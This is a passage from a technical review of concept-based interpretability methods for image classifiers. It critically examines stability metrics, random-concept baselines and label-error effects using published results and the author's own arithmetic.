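In the reference basis, each concept i has a vector with one entry per class. The entry for class l is the sum of a separately trained model's predicted probabilities for l over all images that contain the concept, minus the same sum over all images that don't. Two concepts that make the same species more likely, such as "white body" and "white head" for pigeons, should have vectors that are close together.

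They scored three kinds of concept vector: concept activation vectors taken from a standard image classifier, averaged concept embeddings, and Concept2Vec vectors. Concept2Vec doesn't use images. It adapts a method for learning word vectors, moving concepts closer together if they are often labelled "present" in the same data point.

Raman and colleagues built a benchmark they call the label basis, which uses the training labels and no network. Each concept's vector has one entry per training image, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, so two vectors are close if their concepts' labels seldom differ. The researchers treat this basis as the ground truth and as an upper bound on what the other methods can achieve.

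### The scores, and what chance would give

Even two unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. If a concept has t neighbours in one basis and the other basis picks t of the remaining k − 1 concepts at random, the expected fraction of shared neighbours is t/(k − 1). Raman and colleagues used t = 3, except for the coloured digits, where each digit has one obvious partner and t = 1. The expected fraction is therefore 3/111, or about 0.027, for CUB's 112 concepts; 3/12, or 0.25, for CheXpert's 13; and 1/19, or about 0.05, for the 20 concepts of the coloured digits. These are my calculations, as the paper doesn't report chance levels.

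These are the stability scores:

| Dataset | Concept activation vectors | Concept embeddings | Concept2Vec | Label basis | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| CUB | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| dSprites | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 | roughly 0.1–0.2 |
| CheXpert | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

On CUB, the lists have 336 entries in total, of which two random bases would share about nine. The concept embeddings shared about ten and the concept activation vectors about three (my calculation). By this measure, retraining either model on CUB appears to produce an unrelated set of neighbours.

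The concept activation vectors are also at chance on CheXpert, though 0.26 looks much better than 0.01. Raman and colleagues single out CUB and dSprites as the datasets where both methods are unstable. dSprites doesn't belong on that list, because its scores of 0.56 and 0.71 are far above chance, but CheXpert does for the concept activation vectors. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives Concept2Vec 0.27 on CUB and 0.24 on CheXpert, so it is about equally stable on both (own arithmetic).

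The other metrics need the same treatment. The last column gives the score for two unrelated bases:

| Dataset and metric | Concept activation vectors | Concept embeddings | Concept2Vec | Label basis | Unrelated bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, robustness | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| CUB, responsiveness | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CUB, faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
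| CheXpert, robustness | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| CheXpert, responsiveness | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| CheXpert, faithfulness | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

All the responsiveness scores are close to what unrelated bases would give, which is the right result for a basis learned from coin tosses. But a basis whose neighbours change every time, whatever is done to the data, gets the same score. This is why the concept activation vectors score as the most responsive method on CUB, even though destroying the data changes their neighbours no more than slight noise does. Responsiveness is informative only for a basis that is stable when the data are stable, and on CUB only the label basis clearly meets that condition.

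This near-equality also gives a rough estimate of the chance level on dSprites. Responsiveness there ranges from 0.78 to 0.88, so unrelated bases presumably share 12% to 22% of their neighbours.

The faithfulness and stability scores on CheXpert are compatible. The concept activation vectors agree with the reference basis on about 47% of their neighbours, while agreement between runs is only 0.26, with a spread of 0.07. If each run independently picked 47% of the reference neighbours and filled the other places at random, two runs would share only about 31% of their neighbours (own arithmetic), which is within the spread of the measured value. Each run may well pick up part of the pattern, but a user who has only one run can't tell which part.

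### What can lower the score

Small differences in distance can change a neighbour list substantially. If five concepts lie at almost the same distance from "grey wing", a tiny shift decides which three make the list. On dSprites, where the concepts are only weakly correlated, the label basis had a robustness of 0.19, about what chance would give, although the alteration flipped only 1% of the labels. The label basis is supposed to be an upper bound, but the concept activation vectors scored higher there, at 0.40. A low score may therefore mean that a concept has no clear neighbours, rather than that the model has lost a relation.

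However, near-ties can't explain the results on CUB. Suppose "grey wing" has six equally good relatives, such as the grey tail, back and breast, and every other concept also has six. A model that picked three of the six at random would have a stability of 3/6, or 0.5 (own arithmetic). The measured 0.01 and 0.03 are far below that. Hierarchical clustering, which doesn't depend on short lists, gave the same impression. It placed concepts with similar meanings next to each other for the label basis and Concept2Vec, but showed no visible pattern for the concept embeddings and concept activation vectors.

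Concept2Vec learns from the label table alone, so its training data contains the co-occurrences directly and errors in interpreting images cannot affect it. It still scores only 0.29 on CUB, which means that fewer than a third of the neighbours stay the same when the seed changes. Some of the instability must therefore come from the training procedure or from the measure.

Short training may also have contributed. Raman and colleagues trained the embedding models for 25 epochs (passes through the data) before extracting these vectors, but for 100 epochs on CUB when they tested interventions. They also used only 2,500 training images from CheXpert, which has over 200,000. The comparison is still valid, but the scores apply to these particular models, which are based on methods from 2017 and 2022. Raman and colleagues left newer designs to future work.

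### Does an arbitrary model score worse?

A measure of stability is useful only if it separates models that represent the concepts properly from models with arbitrary weights. Raman and colleagues tested this on their four-concept task with low and high inputs. Their "correct" model fits one weight per concept for each of the two prediction tasks. Their "random" model also has access to the inputs, and its concept weights are drawn at random between 0 and 1. In both models, each concept's vector consists of its two weights.

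The random model was less stable. Both kept their neighbours under slight noise, but under heavy noise only the correct model's neighbours changed.

Neither result could easily have come out differently. The software draws new random weights for each seed, so with t = 1 the neighbours agree by chance a third of the time (own arithmetic). The weights also don't depend on the data, so noise in the data can't change them. The experiment confirms that the measure detects random numbers. An arbitrary mixture in a real concept bottleneck differs because training produces it, and the same procedure may produce the same mixture every time. The correct model is also an imperfect standard, since many sets of weights fit its task equally well and only a convention, such as starting from zero, picks one of them.

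A more realistic comparison would be to train several models that predict equally well, some detecting the named concepts and others relying on known shortcuts, and check whether the two kinds can be distinguished by their stability. An experimenter could arrange this with solid shapes or coloured digits.

#### The link with leakage

Raman and colleagues also compared their metrics with the oracle impurity score, the older measure of inter-concept leakage. On most datasets, the method that scored higher on robustness also had the better impurity score. They conclude that their metrics capture fundamental properties of representations.

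The comparison covers only two methods, concept embeddings and the label basis, on four datasets. The label basis consists of the true labels, which contain no information beyond themselves, so it should have the lower impurity on every dataset. It also has the higher robustness on three of the four. With only two methods, any two measures on which the label basis does better will appear to agree. The reported comparison is of robustness, so it doesn't show that stable models leak less.

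### Co-occurrence as the ground truth

The label basis has a stability of 1.00 on every dataset because its calculation uses no random seed and gives the same result every time. The gap between 1.00 and 0.03 on CUB is therefore between a deterministic calculation and a training run. Concept2Vec, at 0.29, is the fairer comparison.

Its neighbours also only reflect which labels occur together in one dataset. In CheXpert, a lung lesion and a support device may be neighbours because the X-rays are from hospital patients. A model that separates the two would score lower for doing so, although a doctor might prefer that model.

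The label basis can misrepresent even co-occurrence. With Euclidean distance, two label vectors can be close even if the concepts never occur together, contrary to what Raman and colleagues assume. In the invented collection of 1,000 birds, the labels for grey wings and grey tails differ for 60 birds, so their vectors are √60, or about 7.7, apart. Two rare traits that occur in ten birds each, and never in the same bird, have labels that differ for only 20 birds, so their vectors are about 4.5 apart (own arithmetic). The rare traits count as closer because both are absent from nearly every bird. Cosine similarity ranks the two pairs correctly, giving 0 for the rare traits and 0.9 for grey wings and grey tails. Raman and colleagues report that the two measures gave fairly similar neighbours in their bases, so the flaw may not have mattered much in practice.

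On CUB, faithfulness largely measures co-occurrence again, even though its reference basis comes from predictions. Suppose the reference model identified every bird correctly. All photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a concept's entry for species l would be the number of photographs of that species if it has the concept, and minus that number if it doesn't. The entries for two concepts would then differ only for species that have one and not the other, which are the same species that separate their label vectors. With equally many photographs of each species, Euclidean distance would give each concept the same neighbours in both bases (own derivation). The real reference model makes mistakes, which presumably helps to explain why the label basis scores 0.73 and not 1, but part of the label basis's lead over the other methods still comes from how the metric is defined.

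### Shortcuts that survive retraining

A network that learns to recognise a 2 by its colour will probably do so again when retrained with other seeds, because colour is easier to learn than shape. The vectors for "digit 2" and "colour 2" will then be neighbours in every run, and the stability score will be perfect. The score would be just as high for a network that recognised the shape and the colour separately and had learned that they go together.

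For concept activation vectors, the result on the coloured digits hardly depends on the network. The "digit 2" vector comes from training a classifier to separate images that contain a 2 from others, and the "colour 2" vector from training it to separate images in that colour from others. These are the same images in this dataset, so the classifier returns the same vector both times, apart from differences caused by the random choice of examples. Stability and faithfulness are therefore both 1.00 whichever features the network uses. Concept embedding models learn a separate embedding for each concept, so the embeddings for a digit and its colour need not be similar, and these models matched only 87% of the digits and colours correctly.

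A relation that survives every change of seed can still disappear after a modest change to the data. The concept activation vectors on the coloured digits had a perfect score across seeds, but their robustness was 0.12 when Raman and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels and added the noise. On CheXpert, concept embeddings shared about as many neighbours after the alteration (0.50) as after a change of seed (0.44), so the alteration added no noticeable variation beyond what changing the seed already caused.

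The same problem affects the bird example. A detector may predict tail colour from the head in every run because the head always identifies the species. Stability across seeds shows that something in the data, the architecture or the training procedure favours a relation. Testing whether that relation is the one named in the explanation still requires images in which the concepts do not appear in their usual combination.

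Instability is the more useful finding. If retraining with a new seed gives "grey wing" three new neighbours, the old ones can't reflect a fact about birds that the model was bound to learn. The model may still predict species well and detect grey wings correctly, since neither task requires a particular arrangement of the vectors. But the arrangement doesn't show that the concepts are related.

### Variation without retraining

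Concept activation vectors can change even without retraining the network, because they also depend on the random images that an analyst contrasts with the concept images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the network and the concept images fixed and varied only the random images. They prove that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so using ten times as many images cuts the variance to a tenth. The proof assumes mild conditions, including that the vector converges to a limiting direction as N grows. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models agreed with the formula.

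The importance score that analysts compute from the vector, by contrast, usually stopped getting more stable beyond a certain N. For a class such as "zebra", this score is the share of zebra images for which a small push along the "striped" vector raises the zebra output. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the remaining instability to borderline images, where the effect is so close to zero that the slightest change in the vector flips its sign. Suppose the push clearly raises the output for 50 of 100 zebra images and clearly lowers it for 30, while the other 20 are borderline and flip together. The score is then 0.7 in some runs and 0.5 in others, however many random images the analyst uses (own arithmetic). A score of 0.5 means no consistent effect, so analysts who got different scores would disagree about whether stripes matter.

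Averaging over s separate runs divides the variance of the score by s, which supports the repeated fits that Kim and colleagues recommended when they introduced the method. For the vector itself, Wenkmann and Garreau advise a single run with as many random images as the available computing allows. They found that subtracting the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images gave the most stable vector for a given amount of computing. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a similar result on two-dimensional toy data. Vectors from a classifier that depends only on the points nearest its boundary changed with the random seed, while vectors that follow the overall pattern of the activations kept pointing in the right direction.

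Some of the instability that Raman and colleagues found may be sampling noise, because they contrasted each concept with only three other randomly chosen concepts. More random examples would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't ensure that the vector represents only the concept it is named after, since the direction it converges to can be just as entangled as the noisy estimates. If a network has seen red only on triangles, its "red" vector will still partly represent "triangle", however many random examples are used.

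#### Layers

Nicolson and colleagues compared vectors for the same concept from different layers of a network. They call two vectors consistent if adding one in the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other in the later layer. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats at intervals of the concept vector. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. In their tests, the vectors for a concept were closer to consistent than random vectors, but never fully consistent.

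They then checked whether the importance scores from different layers at least agree on whether a concept's influence is positive or negative. Their agreement score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on their synthetic Elements data and 0.868 for a network trained on everyday photographs. With four layers, random signs would average 0.375 (own arithmetic). Agreement is therefore common, but 23% of the agreement scores on Elements and 14% on the photographs were 0.5 or lower. For one class in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the vectors in every layer could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy.

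This kind of consistency differs from stability across seeds because it involves only one network. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents a different part of the same concept, in which case both scores may be correct. Raman and colleagues' measure omits this source of variation.

#### Concept lists

Label-free concept bottlenecks have another source of randomness because a language model writes their concept list. Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a new list for ImageNet's 1,000 classes of everyday photographs, then retrained the model. After filtering, the new list had 4,380 concepts and the original had 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89% with the new list and averaged 71.95% with the original. The difference is about the same as the spread between training runs with the same list.

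The explanations changed more. Oikarinen and colleagues show two randomly chosen photographs for which the main concepts and their weights differ between the models. For one photograph, both models relied on "wipes" and "toiletries" but gave them different contributions. They present this as evidence that the method is consistent, because accuracy hardly changed and all the concepts were relevant. That is fair for accuracy, but someone who reads the weights to learn why the model chose a class would get two answers and couldn't use accuracy to choose between them. Two photographs are too few to tell how often this happens, and the neighbour measure can't be applied directly because the two lists contain different concepts.

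A starker example comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The filters normally applied to the concept list remove duplicates and concepts that restate the class. With these filters, the largest weights for "automobile" were on four wheels and a steering wheel. Without them, the largest weights were on "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight. Accuracy was 86.26% with the filters and 86.56% without them.

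#### Corrupted images

An explanation can also change when only the input changes. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity to compare a label-free bottleneck with a new design that places concepts in a curved space. It measured the overlap between sets of concepts as the number they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The label-free model's concepts changed quickly as the corruption increased, while the new design kept an overlap above 0.7 even at the highest level. The two models' overlaps differed by about 0.35 throughout. This test resembles Raman and colleagues' robustness test but does not retrain the model on the altered data, so a model could pass it even if retraining with a new seed would replace its relations.

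### Concepts discovered without labels

The question is most direct for methods that discover concepts without labels, because no name links a direction in one run to a direction in another. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) trained a network on bird photographs twice, from the same pretrained weights but with different seeds. The concepts changed, with an average similarity of about 0.89 between the runs, compared with about 0.80 between networks pretrained by different methods. Starting from the same pretrained weights probably makes the runs more alike than training from scratch would, and the test covered only one pair of seeds.

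Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few directions, have received the most thorough seed tests. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders with 131,000 directions each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older type of sparsity penalty all increased the overlap, which may account for the earlier result. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports the effect of size, since its autoencoders with 15 directions matched 93.3% of them across five seeds. The overlap also depends on which directions are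 counted. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found near-perfect agreement across seeds for the directions that carry the most energy, though the full set looked unstable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a direction reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The directions that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstructing the activations, and together they spanned much the same subspace in every run.

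Gerasimov and colleagues' last finding has a counterpart in concept bottlenecks. Two runs may pick out the same region of the activations but divide it among their vectors differently. For example, one model may score the wing and another the sum of wing and tail. The neighbour lists can then change completely even though the concept layer contains the same information. Raman and colleagues' measure can't distinguish this case from one where the runs contain different information. One could check by fitting a linear map from one run's concept scores to the other's. If the map predicts the scores well on new images, the runs contain the same information and differ only in how they divide it among the named concepts.

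## Random projections: why meaningless concepts can classify well

Retraining tests whether the same relations between concepts reappear. The other common control is to replace the concepts with meaningless ones and measure whether the model performs worse.

The idea goes back to Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors for their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They fit a concept's vector about 500 times, each time against different random images, then use a t-test to check whether the concept's importance scores differ from 0.5, the value for no consistent effect. In one layer of an image classifier, some "dotted" vectors had high scores for zebras, but they failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

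A concept that passes the test has a reliable effect on the output, but its vector may still represent something other than the named concept. The "red" vector that partly represented "triangle" in the Elements data could pass the test for the class "striped triangles". When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits.

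Another weakness of the test is that it uses the same concept images in all 500 runs. Suppose an analyst uses 30 random images as the "concept", contrasts them with 30 new random images in each run, and takes the difference between the two averages as the vector. Suppose also that a push along this vector has the same effect on every zebra image, as it does when only linear layers follow. Each run's score is a share of the zebra images, so it is then either 0 or 1. The average over many runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which 30 images the analyst picked as the concept. With 500 runs, any average outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 counts as significant, so the meaningless concept passes about nine times in ten (own arithmetic). In real networks, the effects vary more between images. A stricter control would score many random sets in the same way and check whether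 the real concept stands out from them.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in an experiment where the answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, varying how reliable the captions were. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on the picture itself. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results of this test.

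In a concept bottleneck, one can replace all the concepts at once with meaningless ones, train the final layer on their scores, and compare the accuracy with the original model's.

### How random scores keep the information

A random concept is a direction whose entries are random numbers. Its score for an image is the sum of the network's activations weighted by those numbers. A single score reveals little about the activations, but with enough scores one can work them out.

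Take a network with only two activations, a₁ and a₂, that predicts "gull" whenever a₁ − a₂ is positive. Draw two random directions, (1, −2) and (−1, 3), and name them "grey wing" and "hooked beak" for no reason at all. The scores are

grey wing = a₁ − 2a₂

hooked beak = −a₁ + 3a₂

Adding twice the first score to the second gives a₁ − a₂, the original gull total. A final layer with a weight of 2 on "grey wing" and 1 on "hooked beak" therefore classifies every photograph exactly as the original network does. For example, a photograph with activations of 3 and 1 has scores of 1 and 0, so its total is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, the same as 3 − 1 (own arithmetic, here and wherever this example returns). These weights would look reasonable to a birdwatcher, since gulls often have grey wings and hooked beaks.

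A third random direction, (1, 1), named "red head", adds no information but makes the weights arbitrary. Weights of 0, −1/2 and 1/2 on the three concepts give the same totals as 2, 1 and 0, so "grey wing" can have a weight of 0 and appear irrelevant. With only one random concept, some information is lost. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions around zero, a single random score classifies 75% of the photographs correctly on average.

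Schmalwasser and colleagues generalise this to activations with d numbers that all lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions. Write the activations as a = Uz, where z is a list of m coordinates and U converts it into d activations. Let P be a matrix with K random directions as its rows, where K is at least m. The concept scores are then

c = Pa = (PU)z

With probability 1, the columns of PU are linearly independent. A matrix called the pseudoinverse, written (PU)†, therefore recovers z from the scores, and multiplying by U restores the activations:

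a = U(PU)†c

If the original classifier multiplies the activations by a matrix W, the final layer can give the same predictions by using W U(PU)† as its class weights. In the gull example, m, d and K are all 2, but two random concepts would still be enough if the network had 512 activations that varied only within a plane.

The construction also works when an invertible function such as tanh squashes the scores, but the final layer must then undo the squashing, which a linear layer can't do. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not squash the scores in their experiments.

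#### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Real activations don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. A more general argument uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). Projecting a finite set of points onto enough random directions and rescaling the result very probably keeps all the distances between the points almost the same. Images that were far apart in the network remain far apart in the random scores, so a classifier can still separate them.

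The number of directions required grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and with the precision required. Schmalwasser and colleagues also list the original number of dimensions as a main factor, but the standard bound doesn't contain it. In a common version, keeping every squared distance among N points within a fraction ε of its original value takes about

4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

directions. For 10,000 images and a tolerance of 20%, that is about 2,100 (own arithmetic). Many networks have only 512 activations to begin with, so the lemma can't explain why far fewer random concepts often work.

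Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the result for points on a smooth curved surface, or manifold, which covers all the activations the network could produce. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of d. If the activations vary in far fewer than d ways, as earlier studies suggest, far fewer than d random concepts may be enough to preserve them. The constant is unspecified, so this version can't be used to calculate how many concepts a particular network needs. It also guarantees only that the information is preserved, and classifying points on a curved surface may require a non-linear classifier.

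#### The error with fewer concepts than activations

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, ask how well a linear final layer can do when there are fewer random concepts than activations. They take any linear classifier with weights w and approximate its output as closely as possible from k random scores. On average over the random draws, the squared error is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

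where λ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls in a straight line as random concepts are added, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as activations, the point at which two linear layers can act as any single one.

With 64 random concepts and 512 activations, the bound is still 87.5% of its starting value. If the activations varied equally in every direction, the error would equal the bound, and 64 random scores would capture only an eighth of the variation in the classifier's output (own arithmetic). In practice, random scores do much better when most of the variation lies in a few directions. The classification is also correct as long as the right class has the highest total, even if that total is inaccurate.

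Good concepts should have an advantage over random directions when there are few of them. According to *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, a concept model's error depends on how many concepts it has and how much of the correct classifier lies outside the directions they span. A short list that covers the correct classifier can beat a classifier trained on the full activations, particularly when training images are scarce. Random directions are not chosen to cover the classifier, so k of them in a d-dimensional activation space leave, on average, a share 1 − k/d of its squared weights uncovered. The random baseline is therefore easier to beat with 10 concepts than with 500.

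### Random against learned concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared random and learned concepts on photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and birds (CUB), and on images of synthetic shapes (Elements). They drew the entries of each random concept vector from a normal distribution and scaled the vector to length one. They then froze these vectors and trained only a linear final layer with a sparsity penalty. The learned concept vectors came from another labelled dataset or from labels that image-text models assigned.

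On all four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the same network without a concept layer. The learned concepts did only slightly better than an equal number of random ones. The error of a linear decoder trained to restore the activations from the random scores fell steadily as concepts were added, as the reconstruction argument predicts.

They used a set-up similar to one from Midavaine and colleagues, whose 2024 reproducibility study of post-hoc concept models had already found that random concepts can perform well. Srivastava and colleagues also found that an untrained concept layer comes close to the best possible accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless they limit how many concepts each class may use.

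#### Dividing the concepts among a tree

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) try to make random concepts less useful by changing the architecture. Their model classifies an image step by step through a tree of classes, for example first as an animal or a vehicle and then, if it is an animal, into a smaller group of animals. Each branching point has its own concepts, so a prediction relies mainly on the concepts along one path. In an ordinary "flat" bottleneck, every concept is available for predicting every class.

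For the random baseline, they strung together one to five English words at random and used CLIP's embedding of each phrase as a concept vector. The tree had four branching points, and both models had the same total number of concepts. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Random concepts in total | Flat model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 30% |
| 16 | 72% | 42% |
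| 32 | 84% | 61% |
| 64 | 90% | 76% |
| 128 | 91% | 86% |
| 256 | 92% | 89% |
| 512 | 93% | 90% |

A classifier trained directly on the 512 activations reached about 95%. The flat model came within five points of that using 64 phrases unrelated to the task, so distinguishing these ten classes must take far fewer than 512 directions.

The tree limits the benefit of random concepts mainly because each decision gets fewer of them. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many concepts as the whole flat model, the tree was about as accurate as the flat model. With 60 concepts in total, accuracy fell from 88% with one branching point to 72% with four and 54% with nine. This matches their theory, in which the number of random concepts needed is proportional to d for the flat model and to d times the number of branching points for the tree.

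With real concepts in place of random phrases, the results depend on the task:

| Dataset and number of concepts | Flat, random | Flat, real (LaBo) | Tree, random | Tree, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Human actions, 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB, 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
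| Small photographs, 200 classes, 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

LaBo, an earlier method, has a language model write the concepts and then selects a useful subset. On everyday objects, it beats random phrases by only one to three points in the flat model, but on birds it beats them by 13. Telling 200 species apart evidently requires finer distinctions, which random directions capture less well.

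Wang and Paschke measure the value of real concepts by the relative gain in accuracy over random ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 20% for the tree and 2% for LaBo. They take the tree's larger gain to mean that it relies more on meaningful concepts. But the two models are almost equally accurate with real concepts, so nearly all of the difference in gain comes from the tree's lower accuracy with random ones.

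Part of the gain may also come from selection. For the tree, Wang and Paschke choose the real concepts whose scores best predict the classes, but they apparently draw the random phrases without selecting among them. In another experiment, a tree with real concepts picked at random from the candidates reached 81% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on CUB. The CIFAR-10 result is much closer to the 76% for random phrases than to the 92% for selected real concepts. Selecting the most useful phrases from a large random pool would be a fairer baseline.

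The tree's explanations contain odd concepts even when its answer is right. It used "colored cue ball markings" to help classify a photograph of bowling, and "child-sized cleaning tool" to help classify one of a weightlifter, perhaps because the lift is called the clean and jerk.

### Replacing the final layer with the correct rule

Random concepts can do well because the final layer is trained to fit whatever scores it receives. Schmalwasser and colleagues remove this flexibility in an experiment on Elements. Each image shows one object, whose shape, colour and texture determine its class, one of 36. The correct rule from concepts to classes is therefore known and can replace the trained final layer. If the "red", "striped" and "square" scores track those properties, the rule should give the right class.

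They learned the concept vectors in eight ways. Four used true concept labels on different kinds of images: the task's own images, images with several objects that all share the concept, images in which at least one object has it, and abstract patterns quite unlike the task's images. The other four used the task's own images with imperfect labels. In one, they flipped a quarter of the true labels at random. In the other three, they took the labels from CLIP, from the image network DINOv3, or from the object detector Grounding DINO, which is the method of VLG-CBM by Srivastava and colleagues.

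| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| At least one object with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
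| CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With a trained final layer, all eight models reach almost perfect accuracy. When the correct rule replaces that layer, accuracy drops to 21% for the model based on abstract patterns and to 4% for the one based on Grounding DINO, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The final layers of these two models had learned to predict the class from scores that did not match the concept names.

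Concept accuracy doesn't reveal these failures reliably. The 36 classes could come from four shapes, three colours and three textures. Each image would then contain three of the ten concepts, and always answering "absent" would be right 70% of the time (own arithmetic). The concept accuracy in the second row matches that figure, yet the rule worked in 99% of cases. The scores there probably rank the colours, shapes and textures correctly but have the wrong cut-off between present and absent. The Grounding DINO model, by contrast, gets most single concepts right but almost no classes.

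The angle between vectors is also an unreliable guide. The model trained on random label errors had concept vectors almost perpendicular to the reference vectors, with an average cosine of 0.02, yet it got 98% of the concepts right.

Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute VLG-CBM's 4% to the object detector, which learned from natural images and struggled to find most of the concepts in drawings of geometric shapes on a white background, though it labeled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. The 4% therefore doesn't show how well VLG-CBM works on ordinary photographs.

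The rule tests the concept scores, but not how the trained final layer uses them. Even for the model with perfect concept scores, a leakage measure showed that the final layer used additional information in those scores. A model can therefore pass this test and still produce misleading class weights.

### Why systematic label errors do more damage

The model trained on labels with 25% random errors still got 98% of the concepts right, because such errors largely cancel out in training. Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs show water, and 200 of those also show a boat. A labeller who writes "boat" whenever there is water makes 100 mistakes, while one who flips a random quarter of the correct labels makes 250.

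The first labeller made fewer mistakes, but a detector trained on the first set of labels learns to recognise water and reports a boat on every empty lake. In the second set, photographs with a boat are labelled "boat" 75% of the time, and photographs without one 25% of the time. A detector that fits these labels well gives scores near 0.75 and 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates the two groups correctly (own arithmetic).

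Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when errors are harmless. At the end of training on the labeller's labels, the average of (predicted score − assigned label) × activation is zero for every activation. If one now measures the loss against the true labels instead, what remains is

average of (assigned label − true label) × activation

The learned detector is the best one for the true labels only if this is zero for every activation. Label errors that correlate with the presence of water violate this condition because some activations respond to water, and training can lower its loss by using those activations.

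Random flips don't strictly meet the condition either. A flip can only change a present concept to "absent" and an absent one to "present", so the errors still depend on the concept and on any activation that tracks it. In the boat example, this narrows the range of scores but leaves their order unchanged. Schmalwasser and colleagues found no significant pattern of correlation between random errors and single activations, but a clear one for all three image models. They found the same on CUB for the first 50 concepts, although the CUB labels they treat as true also contain errors.

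They suggest ranking labelling methods by the average size of these correlations. On Elements, this puts Grounding DINO first at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. The differences are small, and the order of Grounding DINO and DINOv3 is reversed under the correct rule, where Grounding DINO gets 4% and DINOv3 gets 78%. The measure may detect that something is wrong with the labels, but it doesn't predict how much they will harm classification.

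#### Concepts from the wrong kind of image

The model trained on abstract patterns had correct labels, and it recognised the concepts in 98% of cases on images like those it had learned from. On the task's images, this fell to 77%. To anticipate such failures without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues train another classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is e, they compute

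2(1 − 2e)

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. The easier the images are to tell apart, the less one should trust concepts carried over from one kind to the other.

Across the four kinds of image in Elements, this number correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. Between CUB and Broden, a general dataset of labelled concepts, the correlation was above 0.85, but two datasets give only four pairings, so this result adds little. The method also assumes that a concept means the same thing in both datasets, but the researchers had to match CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body".

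### The argument from random baselines

The argument against using accuracy as evidence has three premises:

1. Random directions do not represent the concepts whose names they are given.
2. A model with random directions is about as accurate as one with the same number of learned concepts.
3. If a result is just as likely without meaningful concepts as with them, it is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

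It follows that a model's accuracy is not evidence that its concepts are named correctly. The first premise is safe for directions made of random numbers, because in a space of 512 dimensions the cosine between such a direction and any given concept vector is typically about 0.04 in size (own arithmetic). Phrases of English words are a weaker control, since a word may happen to describe something in the picture.

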